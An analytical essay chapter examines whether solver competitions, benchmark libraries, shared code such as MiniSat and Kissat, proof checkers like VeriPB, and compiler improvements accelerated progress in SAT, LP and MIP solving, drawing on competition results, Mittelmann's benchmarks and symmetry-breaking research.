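| Yearly SAT Competition | 2002 | BerkMin (2003), MiniSat (2005) | 1 and 3 years |

The shortest delay in the table is a coincidence. Mittelmann tested no commercial software at first, so his benchmarks can't have prompted the CPLEX team to write version 6.5.

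Progress in SAT solvers helped bring about the SAT Competition. Chaff appeared in 2001, a year before the yearly contests began, and *The International SAT Solver Competitions*, by Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues, names it as one of two new kinds of solver that led researchers to restart the competition. If researchers set up competitions when a field is already advancing quickly, rapid progress will tend to follow even if the competitions contribute nothing.

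### How many matches would chance produce?

If jumps arrive at random, with one every T years on average, the probability that a window of w years contains at least one is:

P = 1 − e^(−w/T)

Biere and colleagues estimate one jump in SAT solving every three to five years. For a three-year window, the formula gives:

- 1 − e^(−3/5) = 45% with a jump every five years;
- 1 − e^(−3/3) = 63% with a jump every three years.

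If jumps occur at random, an arbitrary date has about an even chance of falling less than three years before one. If they were evenly spaced, which is the assumption used for the two-year window in the first chapter, the chance would be 60% to 100%.

A match is therefore weak evidence that a tool was useful, even if we generously assume that every useful tool causes a jump within three years. Under that assumption, a match is certain for a useful tool and 45% to 63% likely for a useless one, so a match multiplies the odds that the tool was useful by only 1.6 to 2.2.

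Matches are even less informative when there are several dates to choose from. With three useless tools whose windows don't overlap, the chance of at least one match is 83% to 95%. MIPLIB has this problem because it has had so many editions. CPLEX 6.5 came two years after the 1996 edition, but a single jump at a random time would have had about a 63% chance of falling in the three years after some edition. This is because the CPLEX record runs from 1991 to 2007, and the three-year windows after the four editions in that period cover ten of its 16 years.

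### What developers and organisers say changed

The organisers' best evidence is that solvers became more reliable. Many solvers crashed or gave wrong answers in the 2002 competition. About ten years later, Järvisalo and colleagues wrote that solvers hardly ever crashed and that some could run for days on hard problems. They also think the chance of winning encouraged people to invent and program new techniques, and that the contests drew in students. The main track had 78 entries in 2011.

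They conclude that the competitions contributed significantly to SAT solvers' fast progress. Simon and colleagues credit many breakthroughs before 2002 to testing algorithms on real problems. Both groups ran the competition, and neither identifies a technique that would have come later without it.

Chaff shows how a collection of problems can shape a solver. Engineers had begun to use SAT for bounded model checking, which tests whether a design such as a chip can reach an error within a fixed number of steps. The resulting formulas could have more than 100,000 variables. Simon and colleagues write that Chaff's developers designed it for such formulas from the start and that most of its techniques were not new. However, the demand for a fast solver came from an application and didn't depend on a competition.

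For LP, Netlib's notes include a small experiment by Bixby. He ran CPLEX on an airline scheduling problem called DFL001, using different rules for choosing the next corner in the simplex method. With a simple rule, CPLEX needed 465,810 steps just to find an allowed plan. With its default rule, it solved the whole problem in 94,337 steps. With a rule called steepest edge and a different scaling of the numbers, it took 25,803. Bixby later listed steepest-edge versions of the dual simplex method among the most important LP advances of around 1990. Fewer steps don't guarantee a proportional saving in time, and the notes contain no evidence that DFL001 led anyone to the idea. But having a hard problem that everyone could download made the benefit easier to see.

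The same problem also exposed unreliable answers. MINOS reported several different "optimal" values for it when run from different starting points and on different machines. CPLEX and an interior-point solver both returned a different value. Without a shared problem and a reference value, a developer could easily have accepted a wrong answer.

MIPLIB's supporters make broader claims. MIPLIB's website calls the library an important stimulus for researchers, and Gurobi's *MIPLIB 2024 Call for Submissions* credits work on the library's problems with producing many new algorithmic ideas. Neither gives an example, and both were meant to persuade people to value or contribute to the library.

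MIPLIB was available for most of the 1990s before commercial MIP solvers changed their search methods, which suggests that a shared benchmark library was not enough to bring about the change. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016), in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, attribute the jump in performance that followed mainly to the backlog of published ideas.

A library could still have helped developers decide which of those ideas to keep. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch point out that detecting small improvements takes several hundred problems or more, and that older studies used too few. The larger recent libraries should therefore be more useful for detecting small gains than the early ones were. A tenfold gain like CPLEX 6.5's would have been obvious on a much smaller set.

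### Do solvers also improve on new problems?

Developers who fit their solvers to past benchmarks can improve the measured results without helping users much. The SAT Competition's organisers have tried to prevent this since the beginning. In 2002 they renamed the variables and reordered the clauses of newly submitted problems, and one organiser kept all submissions secret from the others.

Since 2017, each team has had to bring 20 new problems. Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021), in *SAT Competition 2020*, describe how the rule worked that year:

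1. Contributors submitted 1,260 new problems.
2. The organisers removed every problem that MiniSat could solve in under ten minutes, which left 1,012.
3. They picked at random from each contributor's problems, with a maximum of 14 per contributor, until they had 300.
4. They added 100 problems from earlier competitions.

A separate ranking that year counted only newly submitted problems, and the same solvers ranked highest. This suggests that they didn't win by memorising old problems. It doesn't fully rule out tuning, because each team knew the problems it had submitted. It also doesn't show how much solvers had improved since earlier years.

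The SAT Museum's data are a better test of long-term progress. MiniSat (2008) solves about four times as many of the 2022 competition's problems as Chaff, and neither team could have tuned its solver on a competition held over a decade later. Even if some of the 2022 problems are older, a gap this large is strong evidence of general improvement.

Mittelmann has found signs of overfitting in optimisation solvers. His test set for finding optimal LP solutions contains 49 public problems and 16 hidden ones. On the public problems, Huawei's solver OptVerse took 1.45 times as long as COPT. On all 65 it took 1.76 times as long, which implies a ratio of roughly three on the hidden problems alone. For two open-source solvers, CLP and HiGHS, the ratio to COPT hardly changed when the hidden problems were included. But with only 16 hidden problems, a few that happen to suit COPT could explain much of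 the difference.

His MIP results are more striking. In 2025 he randomly reordered the rows and columns of the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark problems. Later he reordered them again with a new random seed and reran the solvers:

| Solver | Average time, first ordering | Average time, second ordering |
|---|---|---|
| OptVerse | 117 seconds | 173 seconds |
| COPT | 133 seconds | 101 seconds |
| HiGHS | 880 seconds | 743 seconds |
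| SCIP | 1,175 seconds | 1,003 seconds |

OptVerse fell from first place to being 72% slower than COPT. The other solvers may have got faster because of updates, but only OptVerse slowed down, as one would expect if its developers had tuned it too closely to particular versions of the problems. Mittelmann calls OptVerse "the AI code" and lists over-tuning with machine learning as a threat to his benchmarks.

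### Winning without advancing the field

A competition can also reward entries that add nothing new. A portfolio solver combines existing solvers, for example by running last year's winners side by side. Järvisalo and colleagues note that this is an easy way to do well, although such a solver can't solve any problem that its components couldn't. Olivier Roussel, one of those colleagues, entered a very simple portfolio in 2011 to show how far the approach could go. Its solvers didn't communicate, yet it did unexpectedly well. By 2020, the rules excluded portfolios of other teams' solvers from the main awards.

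The organisers viewed small changes to an existing solver more favourably. From 2009 they ran a special track for modified versions of MiniSat, and later of Glucose. In 2020 an entry could differ from the original by up to 1,000 characters. Froleyks and colleagues defend the idea by noting that several past advances needed only small modifications. A winning solver that differs little from the previous year's winner may therefore be a real improvement, but it may also have won through luck or tuning.

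Competition organisers discussed problems with benchmark sets at a seminar in October 2025. In the seminar report, *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues say that benchmark sets often favour problems that current tools already handle well, and that reusing unrepresentative sets encourages overfitting. Malte Helmert told the seminar that in automated planning, where programs work out sequences of actions, a type of problem is effectively "burned" for future contests once it becomes public. The panel also saw a benefit in the influence competitions have on developers. When the planning competitions included tasks that were hard for current programs even to write out in full, researchers began to work on that difficulty. This shows that competitions can change what people work on, but not that they make the whole field progress faster.

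A new benchmark can also make progress look faster for a while. When MIPLIB 2003 came out, 35 of its 60 problems were unsolved. A year later 21 were still unsolved, and it took another seven years to reduce that number to 4. Early progress was probably quick because a new list of unsolved problems attracts attention and because the easiest ones were solved first. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch warn that these counts include the effect of faster computers. They also think the counts probably overstate progress, because developers tune their solvers on the library.

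### Why vendors left the public benchmarks

Commercial developers have withdrawn from Mittelmann's benchmarks several times:

- In 2007, Dash, which then owned Xpress, asked Mittelmann to leave it out after he published a comparison with CPLEX. Xpress returned in 2010 under its new owner, FICO.
- In late 2018, CPLEX, Xpress and Gurobi all dropped out after Gurobi's misleading comparison. FICO's stated reason was that public benchmarks had limited value for its customers.
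- In November 2019, Mittelmann restored some of Gurobi's results, according to his *Decision Tree for Optimization Software*.
- In August 2024, Gurobi withdrew, as Mittelmann, in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, records. MindOpt followed on 24 December.

Gurobi explained that many of the test sets were no longer a suitable size, and that Mittelmann lacked the resources to check solutions rigorously and detect over-tuned solvers. The OptVerse results suggest that the concern about tuning was reasonable. Gurobi may also have had other reasons, since a market leader has little to gain from a public test it might lose.

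If public rankings had been speeding up progress in commercial solvers, that progress should have slowed once the main vendors left the rankings. Nobody outside the companies can check whether it did, because there is no independent comparison of solver versions since 2020.

### When the benchmark starts the record

To show that a benchmark sped up a field, one needs to know how fast the field was moving before. Benchmarks usually make the measurement possible in the first place, so the record often has no earlier part:

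| Record | First year | Benchmark or competition |
|---|---|---|
| SAT Museum | 1992 | First SAT competition, 1992 |
| CPLEX on MIPs | 1991 | First MIPLIB, 1991 |
| CPLEX on LPs | 1988 | Netlib, about 1985 |

None of these records shows how fast the field was improving before the benchmark was introduced, so they can't show whether progress sped up afterward. Rerunning old solvers on new problems doesn't solve this, because few programs survive from that earlier period, when nobody had a reason to keep them.

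New editions also interrupt the count of solved problems. In Mittelmann's results, Gurobi solved 78 of the 87 MIPLIB 2010 benchmark problems on a single thread in 2011 and all 87 by 2017. The count could then rise no further on that set, and it started again on a harder one.

Bixby writes that the basic form of LP algorithms stayed more or less constant from the early 1970s into the mid-1980s, before the rapid gains began. Progress therefore seems to have sped up at about the time Netlib appeared. But Karmarkar's interior-point paper came out in 1984, within about a year of the first Netlib results, and without yearly measurements from before 1985, we can't separate the effects of the two.

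The yearly SAT Competition allows a slightly better comparison, because the SAT Museum includes three solvers from before 2002. The table combines the Museum's six sets, which total 2,000 problems.

| Period | Problems solved at start and end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 133 (Boehm1) to 289 (Chaff) | 9% |
| 2001–2008 | 289 (Chaff) to 924 (MiniSat) | 18% |
| 2008–2022 | 924 (MiniSat) to 1,433 (Kissat-MAB-HyWalk) | 3% |

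Growth doubled in the period when the yearly competition began. It then fell well below its earlier rate while the competition continued, so the competition evidently didn't produce a lasting increase. The slowdown is partly an effect of the measure, since the problems still unsolved are the hardest. The rate for the first period is also very uncertain, because all of that period's growth came from Chaff, in the final year. I think the competition probably helped developers build on Chaff more quickly, but we can't tell from the Museum's data how much they would have achieved without the competition.

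Of the fields covered so far, only factoring has comparable figures from well before and after a competition began. Progress in factoring did not clearly speed up after the RSA challenge introduced prizes and published targets.

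## Did shared solver code and proof checkers speed up progress?

The SAT Competition also requires entrants to publish their source code, so any team can start from the previous year's winner. This made improvements easy to try and quick to spread, but progress in SAT solving didn't visibly speed up once most teams shared a codebase. Proof checkers, which verify a solver's reasoning, have had a more mixed effect. For years the competition's proof rules made it very hard to use a technique called symmetry breaking in the main track. Newer proof formats made this easier from 2023, and a solver that uses symmetry breaking won in 2026.

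### From MiniSat to Kissat

Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson released MiniSat in 2003, partly to help newcomers learn how a modern solver works. The first version had just over 600 lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, but it included clause learning and watched literals. Their paper explained the code in enough detail for readers to write their own solver. They also designed MiniSat so that users could add new kinds of constraints or call it repeatedly on related formulas.

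Other teams soon entered their own versions of MiniSat. SAT-Race's *Results* for 2006 list 16 solvers, including MiniSat 2.0, which came first, and two others with MiniSat in their names. Glucose began as a modified MiniSat, and the Maple solvers that won from 2016 to 2019 descend from the same code.

Kissat replaced MiniSat as the usual starting point for new solvers after 2020. Armin Biere wrote it as a more compact successor to his CaDiCaL, not as a version of MiniSat. Other teams won the SAT Competition with modified versions of Kissat in 2021 and 2022. Glucose's developers returned in 2022 with version 5.0, which did well but won no medals, as one of them wrote in LaBRI's *Most recent news* (2022). A new version of Kissat won in 2024, and the runners-up were descendants of earlier versions, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*. Judging by their names,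 11 of the 14 main-track solvers that year were versions of Kissat or CaDiCaL, as were at least 18 of the 22 in the 2025 results plot.

Parallel solvers use the same code. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs modified copies of Kissat and CaDiCaL on many processor cores at once.

### Gains under a shared codebase

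If shared code speeds up a field, progress should be faster when most teams build on the same solver. The SAT Museum's combined totals, out of 2,000 problems, show the opposite:

| Years | Problems solved at start and end | Who wrote the newer solver | Extra problems per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | 414 (BerkMin) to 711 (MiniSat) | A new team with new code | 149 |
| 2005–2008 | 711 to 924 (MiniSat) | MiniSat's own developers | 71 |
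| 2008–2019 | 924 (MiniSat) to 1,244 (Maple) | Other teams, building on MiniSat | 29 |
| 2019–2020 | 1,244 (Maple) to 1,380 (Kissat) | Biere's team, with separate code | 136 |
| 2020–2022 | 1,380 (Kissat) to 1,433 (Kissat-MAB-HyWalk) | Other teams, building on Kissat | 27 |

The table makes shared code look less effective than it was, partly because the problems left unsolved get harder. A new solver's first-year score also reflects several years of earlier work. CaDiCaL had already solved 1,286 of the problems in 2019, so Kissat solved 94 more than its direct predecessor, not 136 more. Separate code also doesn't guarantee a big gain. Lingeling, which Biere also wrote from scratch, won in 2014 but solved only 38 more problems than Glucose had in 2011.

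New solvers also reuse ideas that other teams tested on shared code. Biere's (2024) tutorial on solver progress covers both Kissat's target phases and the technique of alternating between two styles of search. The 2016 winner, a descendant of MiniSat, already used this technique. Some of the credit for Kissat's gain may therefore belong to people who experimented with MiniSat's code.

The special tracks for small changes to MiniSat and Glucose made such experiments easier to interpret. If two solvers differ by only a few lines, those lines must explain any real difference in their scores, whereas hundreds of design choices could explain a difference between solvers that share no code.

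Shared code probably helped bring in more contributors, but their number has not stayed high. There were 16 entrants in 2006 and 78 entries in the main track in 2011. *SAT Competition 2022*, by Balyo, Heule and colleagues (2022), reports 52 sequential solvers, which run on a single core. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024*, by Heule, Iser and colleagues (2024), reports only 14 in the main track. The organisers may not have counted variants the same way each year, but the fall is large. The new Kissat still won the 2024 contest with a PAR-2 score 19% lower than the runner-up's, so the number of entrants is evidently a poor guide to how much the best solver improves.

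### Integer programming without shared code

The fastest MIP solvers have been commercial products with secret source code, so integer programming offers a rough comparison.

Open alternatives have long existed. In 2000, IBM launched COIN-OR, a collection of open-source optimisation software that came to include the MIP solver CBC. The Zuse Institute Berlin first released SCIP in 2005. HiGHS, which grew out of LP research at the University of Edinburgh, gained a MIP solver in about 2021.

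As far as the records show, the commercial solvers didn't speed up in response. In direct comparisons, CPLEX improved by about 17% a year from 2002 to 2012, when SCIP appeared, compared with 64% a year in the five years around CPLEX's 1998 jump. HiGHS appeared too late for its effect to be tested, because the independent comparisons end in 2020.

The open solvers are still much slower than commercial ones. In Mittelmann's second set of reordered problems, HiGHS took about 7 times as long as the commercial solver COPT, and SCIP took about 10 times as long. Koch and colleagues found that the best MIP solvers sped up by 22% a year. At that rate, the gaps amount to roughly 10 and 12 years of progress.

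Open MIP code has helped in other ways. Tobias Achterberg created SCIP during his doctoral research and later worked on CPLEX and Gurobi, so a company could benefit from an open project without copying its code. Other developers build SCIP into their own solvers. The French laboratory CRIL lists one of these, UWrMaxSat-SCIP, first in one category of the 2026 pseudo-Boolean competition, where every variable is 0 or 1. UWrMaxSat-SCIP solved 179 of 208 problems, while Google's OR-Tools CP-SAT solved 175.

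Measured by the number of benchmark problems solved, SAT solvers gained more than MIP solvers over about twenty years. The 2021 winner solves six times as many of the 2022 SAT problems as Chaff (2001) does. On the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, the best MIP solvers of the early 2000s could solve at most 91 of 240 problems within a day, while those of 2020 solved all 240. That is 2.6 times as many, the highest ratio this set allows. However, MIP solvers sped up more per year, at 22% for the best solvers compared with Grace's figure of 5–15% for SAT.

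Neither field is clearly ahead, so shared code doesn't seem necessary for decades of rapid progress. SAT solving might still have done worse without it, because many SAT developers are academics who fit the work around their other research. Starting from a working solver may matter much more to them than to commercial vendors, who can pay full-time teams from their sales.

### Why symmetry breaking is hard to certify

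Suppose at least two of Ann, Ben and Cy must come to a party, but not all three. The rules treat the three guests alike, so the three possible pairs are mirror images and a solver needs to consider only one. A symmetry breaker can add two clauses before the search:

1. "Not Ann, or Ben" rules out Ann and Cy.
2. "Not Ben, or Cy" rules out Ann and Ben.

Only Ben and Cy remain. In a problem with thousands of variables, such clauses can keep a solver from searching huge numbers of equivalent dead ends.

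Proving that the clauses are safe is difficult. Most steps in a solver's proof show that a new clause follows from earlier ones, but neither of these clauses follows from the party rules, because each excludes a valid guest list. The proof must instead show that one can change any valid list the clauses exclude into another valid list that they allow.

The first clause excludes Ann and Cy, and swapping Ann and Ben turns that pair into Ben and Cy, which is allowed. The second clause excludes Ann and Ben. Swapping Ben and Cy turns that pair into Ann and Cy, which the first clause excludes, so a checker that requires one swap to satisfy every earlier clause will reject it. Swapping Ann and Cy would work in this small example, but large problems may have no single swap that works.

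This was an obstacle in the competition, whose 2022 rules still required proofs in a format called DRAT. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* that DRAT can certify the breaking of a single symmetry. Once a solver has broken one, nobody knows how to certify the breaking of others in general, or whether DRAT can do it.

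MIP solvers, which don't have to produce such proofs, use symmetry breaking by default. The SAT community's demand for proofs may therefore have slowed its adoption of a technique that was routine elsewhere. Another possible reason is that finding symmetries is slow compared with the quick steps of a SAT solver.

### What VeriPB changed

VeriPB is a proof format and checker that works with inequalities as well as clauses. In 2023, Bart Bogaerts and colleagues published a dominance rule for it that lets a repair take several steps. The rule needs an order on the possible solutions. In the party example, Ann can count as 4, Ben as 2 and Cy as 1:

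- Ann and Ben score 6, and the second clause excludes them.
- Swapping Ben and Cy gives Ann and Cy, who score 5. The first clause excludes them.
- Swapping Ann and Ben gives Ben and Cy, who score 3 and satisfy both clauses.

Each swap must preserve the original rules and lower the score. The score can't fall forever, so the swaps must end at a solution that satisfies all the added clauses. The checker can therefore accept each clause without checking the whole chain of swaps.

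The first version of the method was slow on large problems because it wrote the order as one inequality:

2ⁿ⁻¹x₁ + … + 2xₙ₋₁ + xₙ ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹y₁ + … + 2yₙ₋₁ + yₙ

Here the x values describe a candidate solution and the y values describe its mirror image. With 1,000 variables, the largest coefficient has 301 digits. Storing the coefficients takes at least n² bits, which is more than a gigabyte for 100,000 variables.

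Anders and colleagues replaced the huge coefficients with helper variables that record whether the two solutions agree up to a given position. The size of the order then grows in proportion to n. They tested both methods on 982 competition problems from 2020 to 2024 in which Satsuma, a symmetry-breaking program, had found at least one symmetry:

| Task completed within the limits | Old method | New method |
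|---|---|---|
| Writing the proof | 930 | 982 |
| Checking it with VeriPB | 806 | 893 |
| Checking it with CakePB, a formally verified checker | 732 | 799 |

These gains are only in certification. Satsuma adds the same clauses whether it uses the old proofs, the new proofs or none, so the solver that receives them does the same search.

### Three years without a main-track win

The competition seems to have first accepted VeriPB proofs in 2023. Its rules stopped naming DRAT that year. BreakID, an older symmetry breaker that used the dominance rule, also won a special prize that year, as *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) mentions. The 2024 rules list VeriPB among the accepted checkers.

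| Year | Entry with symmetry breaking | Main-track result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | BreakID-Kissat | Second on satisfiable problems, outside the top three overall |
| 2025 | Satsuma-Kissat-sc | Outside the top three |
| 2026 | satsuma-iter+kissat | First |

In 2024, BreakID-Kissat solved 152 satisfiable problems, one fewer than the winning Kissat. On unsatisfiable problems, it was 12th of 14 in the plot legend, which seems to run roughly from best to worst. Slow proof checking probably contributed to its low position, because an unsatisfiable problem doesn't count as solved if the checker runs out of time. VeriPB timed out 25 times, while the other two checkers timed out 17 and 2 times.

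Satsuma looked like a better tool than BreakID. Anders, Brenner and Rattan (2026), in *Satsuma*, report that it recognises more kinds of symmetry, takes less time and speeds up Kissat on competition problems. Yet the 2025 entry did poorly. In the plots from *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, by Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), these were the positions of Satsuma-Kissat-sc and a plain version of Kissat among the 22 solvers:

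| Solver | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissat-sc2025 | 3rd | 16th | 10th |
| Satsuma-Kissat-sc | 12th | 21st | 18th |

These positions also come from plot legends rather than an official ranking, and the two entries may contain different versions of Kissat. Still, proof checking can't be the whole explanation, because the combination also fell behind on satisfiable problems, where a solver only has to supply a solution. The extra clauses probably slowed the search. Anders and colleagues warn that symmetry-breaking clauses can do this, particularly when a formula has a solution.

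### A better way to break symmetries

Orbitopal fixing avoids long lists of extra clauses by fixing the values of some variables instead. Its name and basic idea come from MIP, and Anders and colleagues adapted it to SAT.

Suppose a solver must assign five jobs to four identical machines, and some pairs of jobs can't share a machine. There are 20 variables, one for each combination of job and machine. Because the machines are identical, the solver can put job 1 on machine 1. It then has to try job 2 only on machines 1 and 2, since machines 3 and 4 are no different from machine 2. Similarly, it never has to try job 3 on machine 4. This fixes 7 of the 20 variables before the search starts, so the formula shrinks instead of growing.

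The proofs are simpler too. They don't need the dominance rule and instead use substitution redundancy, which justifies a clause by giving a replacement for some of the variables, such as a swap of two machines. In tests with CaDiCaL, the method took less than 1% of the average solving time. It slowed the solving of satisfiable problems much less than the usual clauses did, but those clauses removed more of the search on unsatisfiable problems.

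Satsuma's 2026 version also adds clauses with one or two conditions, simplifies the formula, and looks for symmetries again in the result. *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) reports that this improved CaDiCaL's PAR-2 score by 22% on the 2025 competition problems and by 12% on the larger anniversary collection.

Those gains are large for SAT solving. On the 2022 problems, PAR-2 fell by an average of 3.7% a year between MiniSat (2008) and the 2021 winner. At that rate, a 12% improvement equals more than three years of progress, and a 22% improvement more than six. The comparison is rough because the problem sets differ. The 2025 figure may also overstate the method's benefit, since its developers could study the test problems while developing it.

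### The 2026 result

The winner of the 2026 main track, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes. The report doesn't give the runner-up's score, so it doesn't show how close the contest was. It does give a second-place score of 282 for the parallel track, where solvers had 32 cores and 1,000 seconds.

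The main-track winners of 2024, 2025 and 2026 solved 306, 327 and 276 problems. The drop in 2026 doesn't mean that solvers got worse, because the organisers choose a new set of problems each year, and the number of problems can change. They also moved the main track to different machines in 2025 and 2026, and the first move cut the available memory from 128 GB to 30 GB. Measuring the gain since 2025 would require running the 2025 and 2026 winners on the same problems and the same machine.

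### Better symmetry breaking or better proofs?

The speedup seems to come from better symmetry breaking. The 22% and 12% improvements compare runs of CaDiCaL with and without Satsuma's changes to the formula. Proofs can't speed up that search, and writing them takes some extra time.

The parallel track supports the same conclusion. Its 2026 rules require a solution for satisfiable problems but no proof for unsatisfiable ones. The Karlsruhe group's solver, Mallob, won this track in 2025, solving 337 problems to the runner-up's 334. It won again in 2026, after the group had added Satsuma, solving 300 to the runner-up's 282. Other changes to Mallob, its rivals and the problem set may explain part of the wider margin. But the group could have used symmetry breaking in this track earlier without certifying it, and did so only once a better version was available.

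The main-track winner needed a way to certify its symmetry breaking, but it may not have needed VeriPB's dominance rule. The 2026 rules, in SAT Competition's *Output Format*, added a separate checker for substitution redundancy, the kind of proof that orbitopal fixing uses. VeriPB probably contributed more to making certified symmetry breaking possible in 2023 than to the win three years later. The three-year delay is also weak evidence of cause and effect, because a jump came every three to five years anyway.

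The demand for proofs may still have influenced the new method. Anders and colleagues made short proofs one of their three design principles, along with using only clauses that fix a single variable. Such clauses are easy to certify and interfere less with the search. A proof system could plausibly lead to a faster solver in this way, but the desire to avoid slowdowns could have led to the same design even without a demand for proofs.

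### Proofs and the pace of progress since 2016

Proof checking could also have helped more broadly by making complicated ideas safer to try. According to Anders and colleagues, solvers have had to produce proofs since 2016. Progress sped up around then on some problem sets but not on others, so the record shows no clear change of pace.

The gain in reliability is clearer. Fleury, one of Kissat's developers, says that researchers later verified the checkers themselves and found bugs in an unverified checker. In 2024, the competition's checkers found no wrong proofs and no faulty solvers.

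The 2025 organisers note that checking a proof takes about as long as solving the problem, though some newer formats are much faster. In 2026, the Karlsruhe group also entered a version of Mallob that checked its proofs as it ran. This version performed much worse than the fast one, but it also used CaDiCaL instead of Kissat, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from checking.

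## Did compilers, numerical libraries and graphics processors produce breaks?

Compilers, numerical libraries and graphics processors can make a solver faster even if nobody improves its method. Most tests of compilers suggest gains of roughly 1% to 4% a year, too small to explain the jumps in SAT solving and integer programming. Graphics processors have produced much larger speedups on some very large linear programs, but only with a different kind of algorithm.

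### Proebsting's law

An optimising compiler rewrites a program so that it gets the same result in fewer or faster steps. If a loop multiplies the same two numbers in each of a million rounds, for example, the compiler can do the multiplication once, before the loop starts. In 1998, the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting suggested that advances in this kind of optimisation double the speed of programs every 18 years. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, retraces the estimate:

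1. Assume that programs run about 4 times as fast with the compiler's optimisations switched on as with them off.
2. Assume that researchers had worked on optimisation for about 36 years.
3. A factor of 4 is two doublings, so each took 18 years.

Proebsting chose the numbers 4 and 36 so that the result, a doubling every 18 years, would resemble Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months. Doubling every 18 years is growth of 3.9% a year.

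Scott measured the first number on a 600 MHz workstation, using the 1995 collection of test programs from SPEC, an industry consortium that publishes such collections for comparing processors. Optimisation made the programs that mostly handle whole numbers 3.3 times as fast on average, and the scientific programs, which mostly handle decimals, 8.1 times as fast. Scott dates the start of the research to 1955. Spread over the following 45 years, these gains work out to 2.7% and 4.8% a year.

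These ratios are a poor measure of progress. Even with optimisation off, Scott's compiler used fairly sophisticated techniques, so his baseline was better than the code of the 1950s. The ratios also can't show when the gains came. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) calls the gap between optimised and unoptimised code the wrong test, and judges that 4% a year probably overstates the gains.

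A 2022 blog post, also called *On Proebsting's Law*, describes a more direct test. Its author used 2010 and 2020 versions of the open-source compiler LLVM to compile a library for processing 3D models. The newer compiler generally produced code that ran 10–20% faster, though a few routines ran up to 5% slower. The author calls the test unscientific, and the library was already highly tuned, which left the compiler less to improve. He suggests, based on these results, that the doubling time should be 50 years and growing.

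### Recent compilers help a few programs a lot

SPEC's 2026 collection has prompted several tests of recent compilers. *SPEC CPU2026* (Li, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 13 and 15 of GCC, another open-source compiler, on nine machines. GCC has a major release about once a year, so the two versions are roughly two years apart. The table shows these results beside the older ones.

| Comparison | Years | Speed-up | Yearly rate |
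|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's estimate | 36 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Scott, whole-number programs | 45 | 3.3 | 2.7% |
| Scott, scientific programs | 45 | 8.1 | 4.8% |
| LLVM 2.7 to 11, one library | 10 | 1.1–1.2 | 0.9–1.8% |
| GCC 13 to 15, SPEC 2017, whole-number | 2 | 1.04 | 2.0% |
| GCC 13 to 15, SPEC 2017, scientific | 2 | 0.99 | −0.5% |
| GCC 13 to 15, SPEC 2026, whole-number | 2 | 1.08 | 3.9% |
| GCC 13 to 15, SPEC 2026, scientific | 2 | 1.05 | 2.5% |

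Li and colleagues suggest that compiler developers had used up most of the possible gains on the 2017 programs after working with them for a decade. The yearly rate therefore depends on the age of the test programs as well as the compiler.

The gains behind these averages were also very uneven. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) made the same GCC comparison on one machine in *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope*. For 43 of the 52 programs, the number of instructions executed and the number completed per clock cycle each changed by less than 10%. But the chess engine Stockfish took 42% as long to run, while a program that searches large graphs took 26% longer.

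jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Rate*, a page of unofficial test results, shows the same pattern. From LLVM 21 to LLVM 22, the average score on the 14 whole-number programs rose by 5%. One encryption program doubled its score, which accounts for the whole rise. From GCC 14 to GCC 15, a machine translation program accounts for nearly all of the 4% gain on the scientific programs. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* confirms the encryption result on three other machines, with gains of 63% to 129%, but could not identify the change in LLVM that caused it.

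A new compiler can therefore produce a jump in a single program's speed. In a record of chess engines run on the same hardware, Stockfish's gain would look like a major advance. However, SPEC's test programs contain no code written for particular processors, so a chess engine that already includes such code, written by hand, would probably gain much less.

### How much of a solver's record could come from compilers?

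Proebsting's rate is far below the 12% a year that Koch and colleagues found for LP algorithms, the 22% for MIP and the 16% for hardware. But their comparison includes about twenty years of better compilers. At 3.9% a year, that's a factor of 2.2:

| Record, 2001–2020 | Measured speed-up | Without a 2.2-fold compiler gain | Remaining yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP algorithms | 9 | 4.2 | 7% |
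| MIP algorithms | 50 | 23 | 17% |

For LP, this is a substantial part of a modest improvement. But commercial solvers are carefully tuned, so the rate from the LLVM test may fit them better. At that rate, compilers would have contributed a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4.

Better compilers can't explain the SAT jump around 2005 or the CPLEX jump of 1998, because both appear in records for which researchers recompiled all the old solvers. At Proebsting's rate, compiler improvements would take 60 years to produce the tenfold gain of CPLEX 6.5.

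Recompiling doesn't remove every benefit of a better compiler from the record. If newer compilers let developers write more complicated solvers without losing speed, or finish them sooner, those gains remain.

### Did better compilers and languages speed up research?

Proebsting thought that programming language research should perhaps concentrate on programmers' productivity instead of optimisation. Scott quotes another researcher, Bill Pugh, who replied that the two go together. An optimising compiler lets people write in a convenient high-level language without making their programs slower.

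*Yannis's Law*, a short web essay, proposes that programmer productivity doubles every six years, which means it grows by about 12% a year. Its author says he means to provoke more than to predict, but he is convinced that with current tools he could redo a competent programmer's work from 15 years earlier in a small fraction of the time. That may well be true, but it is one person's estimate, and it concerns writing known programs rather than inventing better algorithms.

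Neither these compiler tests nor the essay measured how quickly new algorithms appeared. The surveys by Sherry and Thompson and by Grace didn't track tools, so the only evidence is indirect.

Some evidence suggests that gains in programmers' productivity had little effect on algorithmic progress. If that productivity had doubled every six years, it would have risen about a hundredfold in 40 years. Yet researchers improved a larger share of the MIT algorithm families in the 1970s than in any later decade. This is weak evidence about solvers, because many of those families have since reached their theoretical limit and a programming language may hardly matter for improvements worked out on paper.

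The CPLEX jump came mainly from implementing ideas that had already been published, which suggests that programming time can affect progress. But nobody has shown that a better language or compiler made that work possible in 1998.

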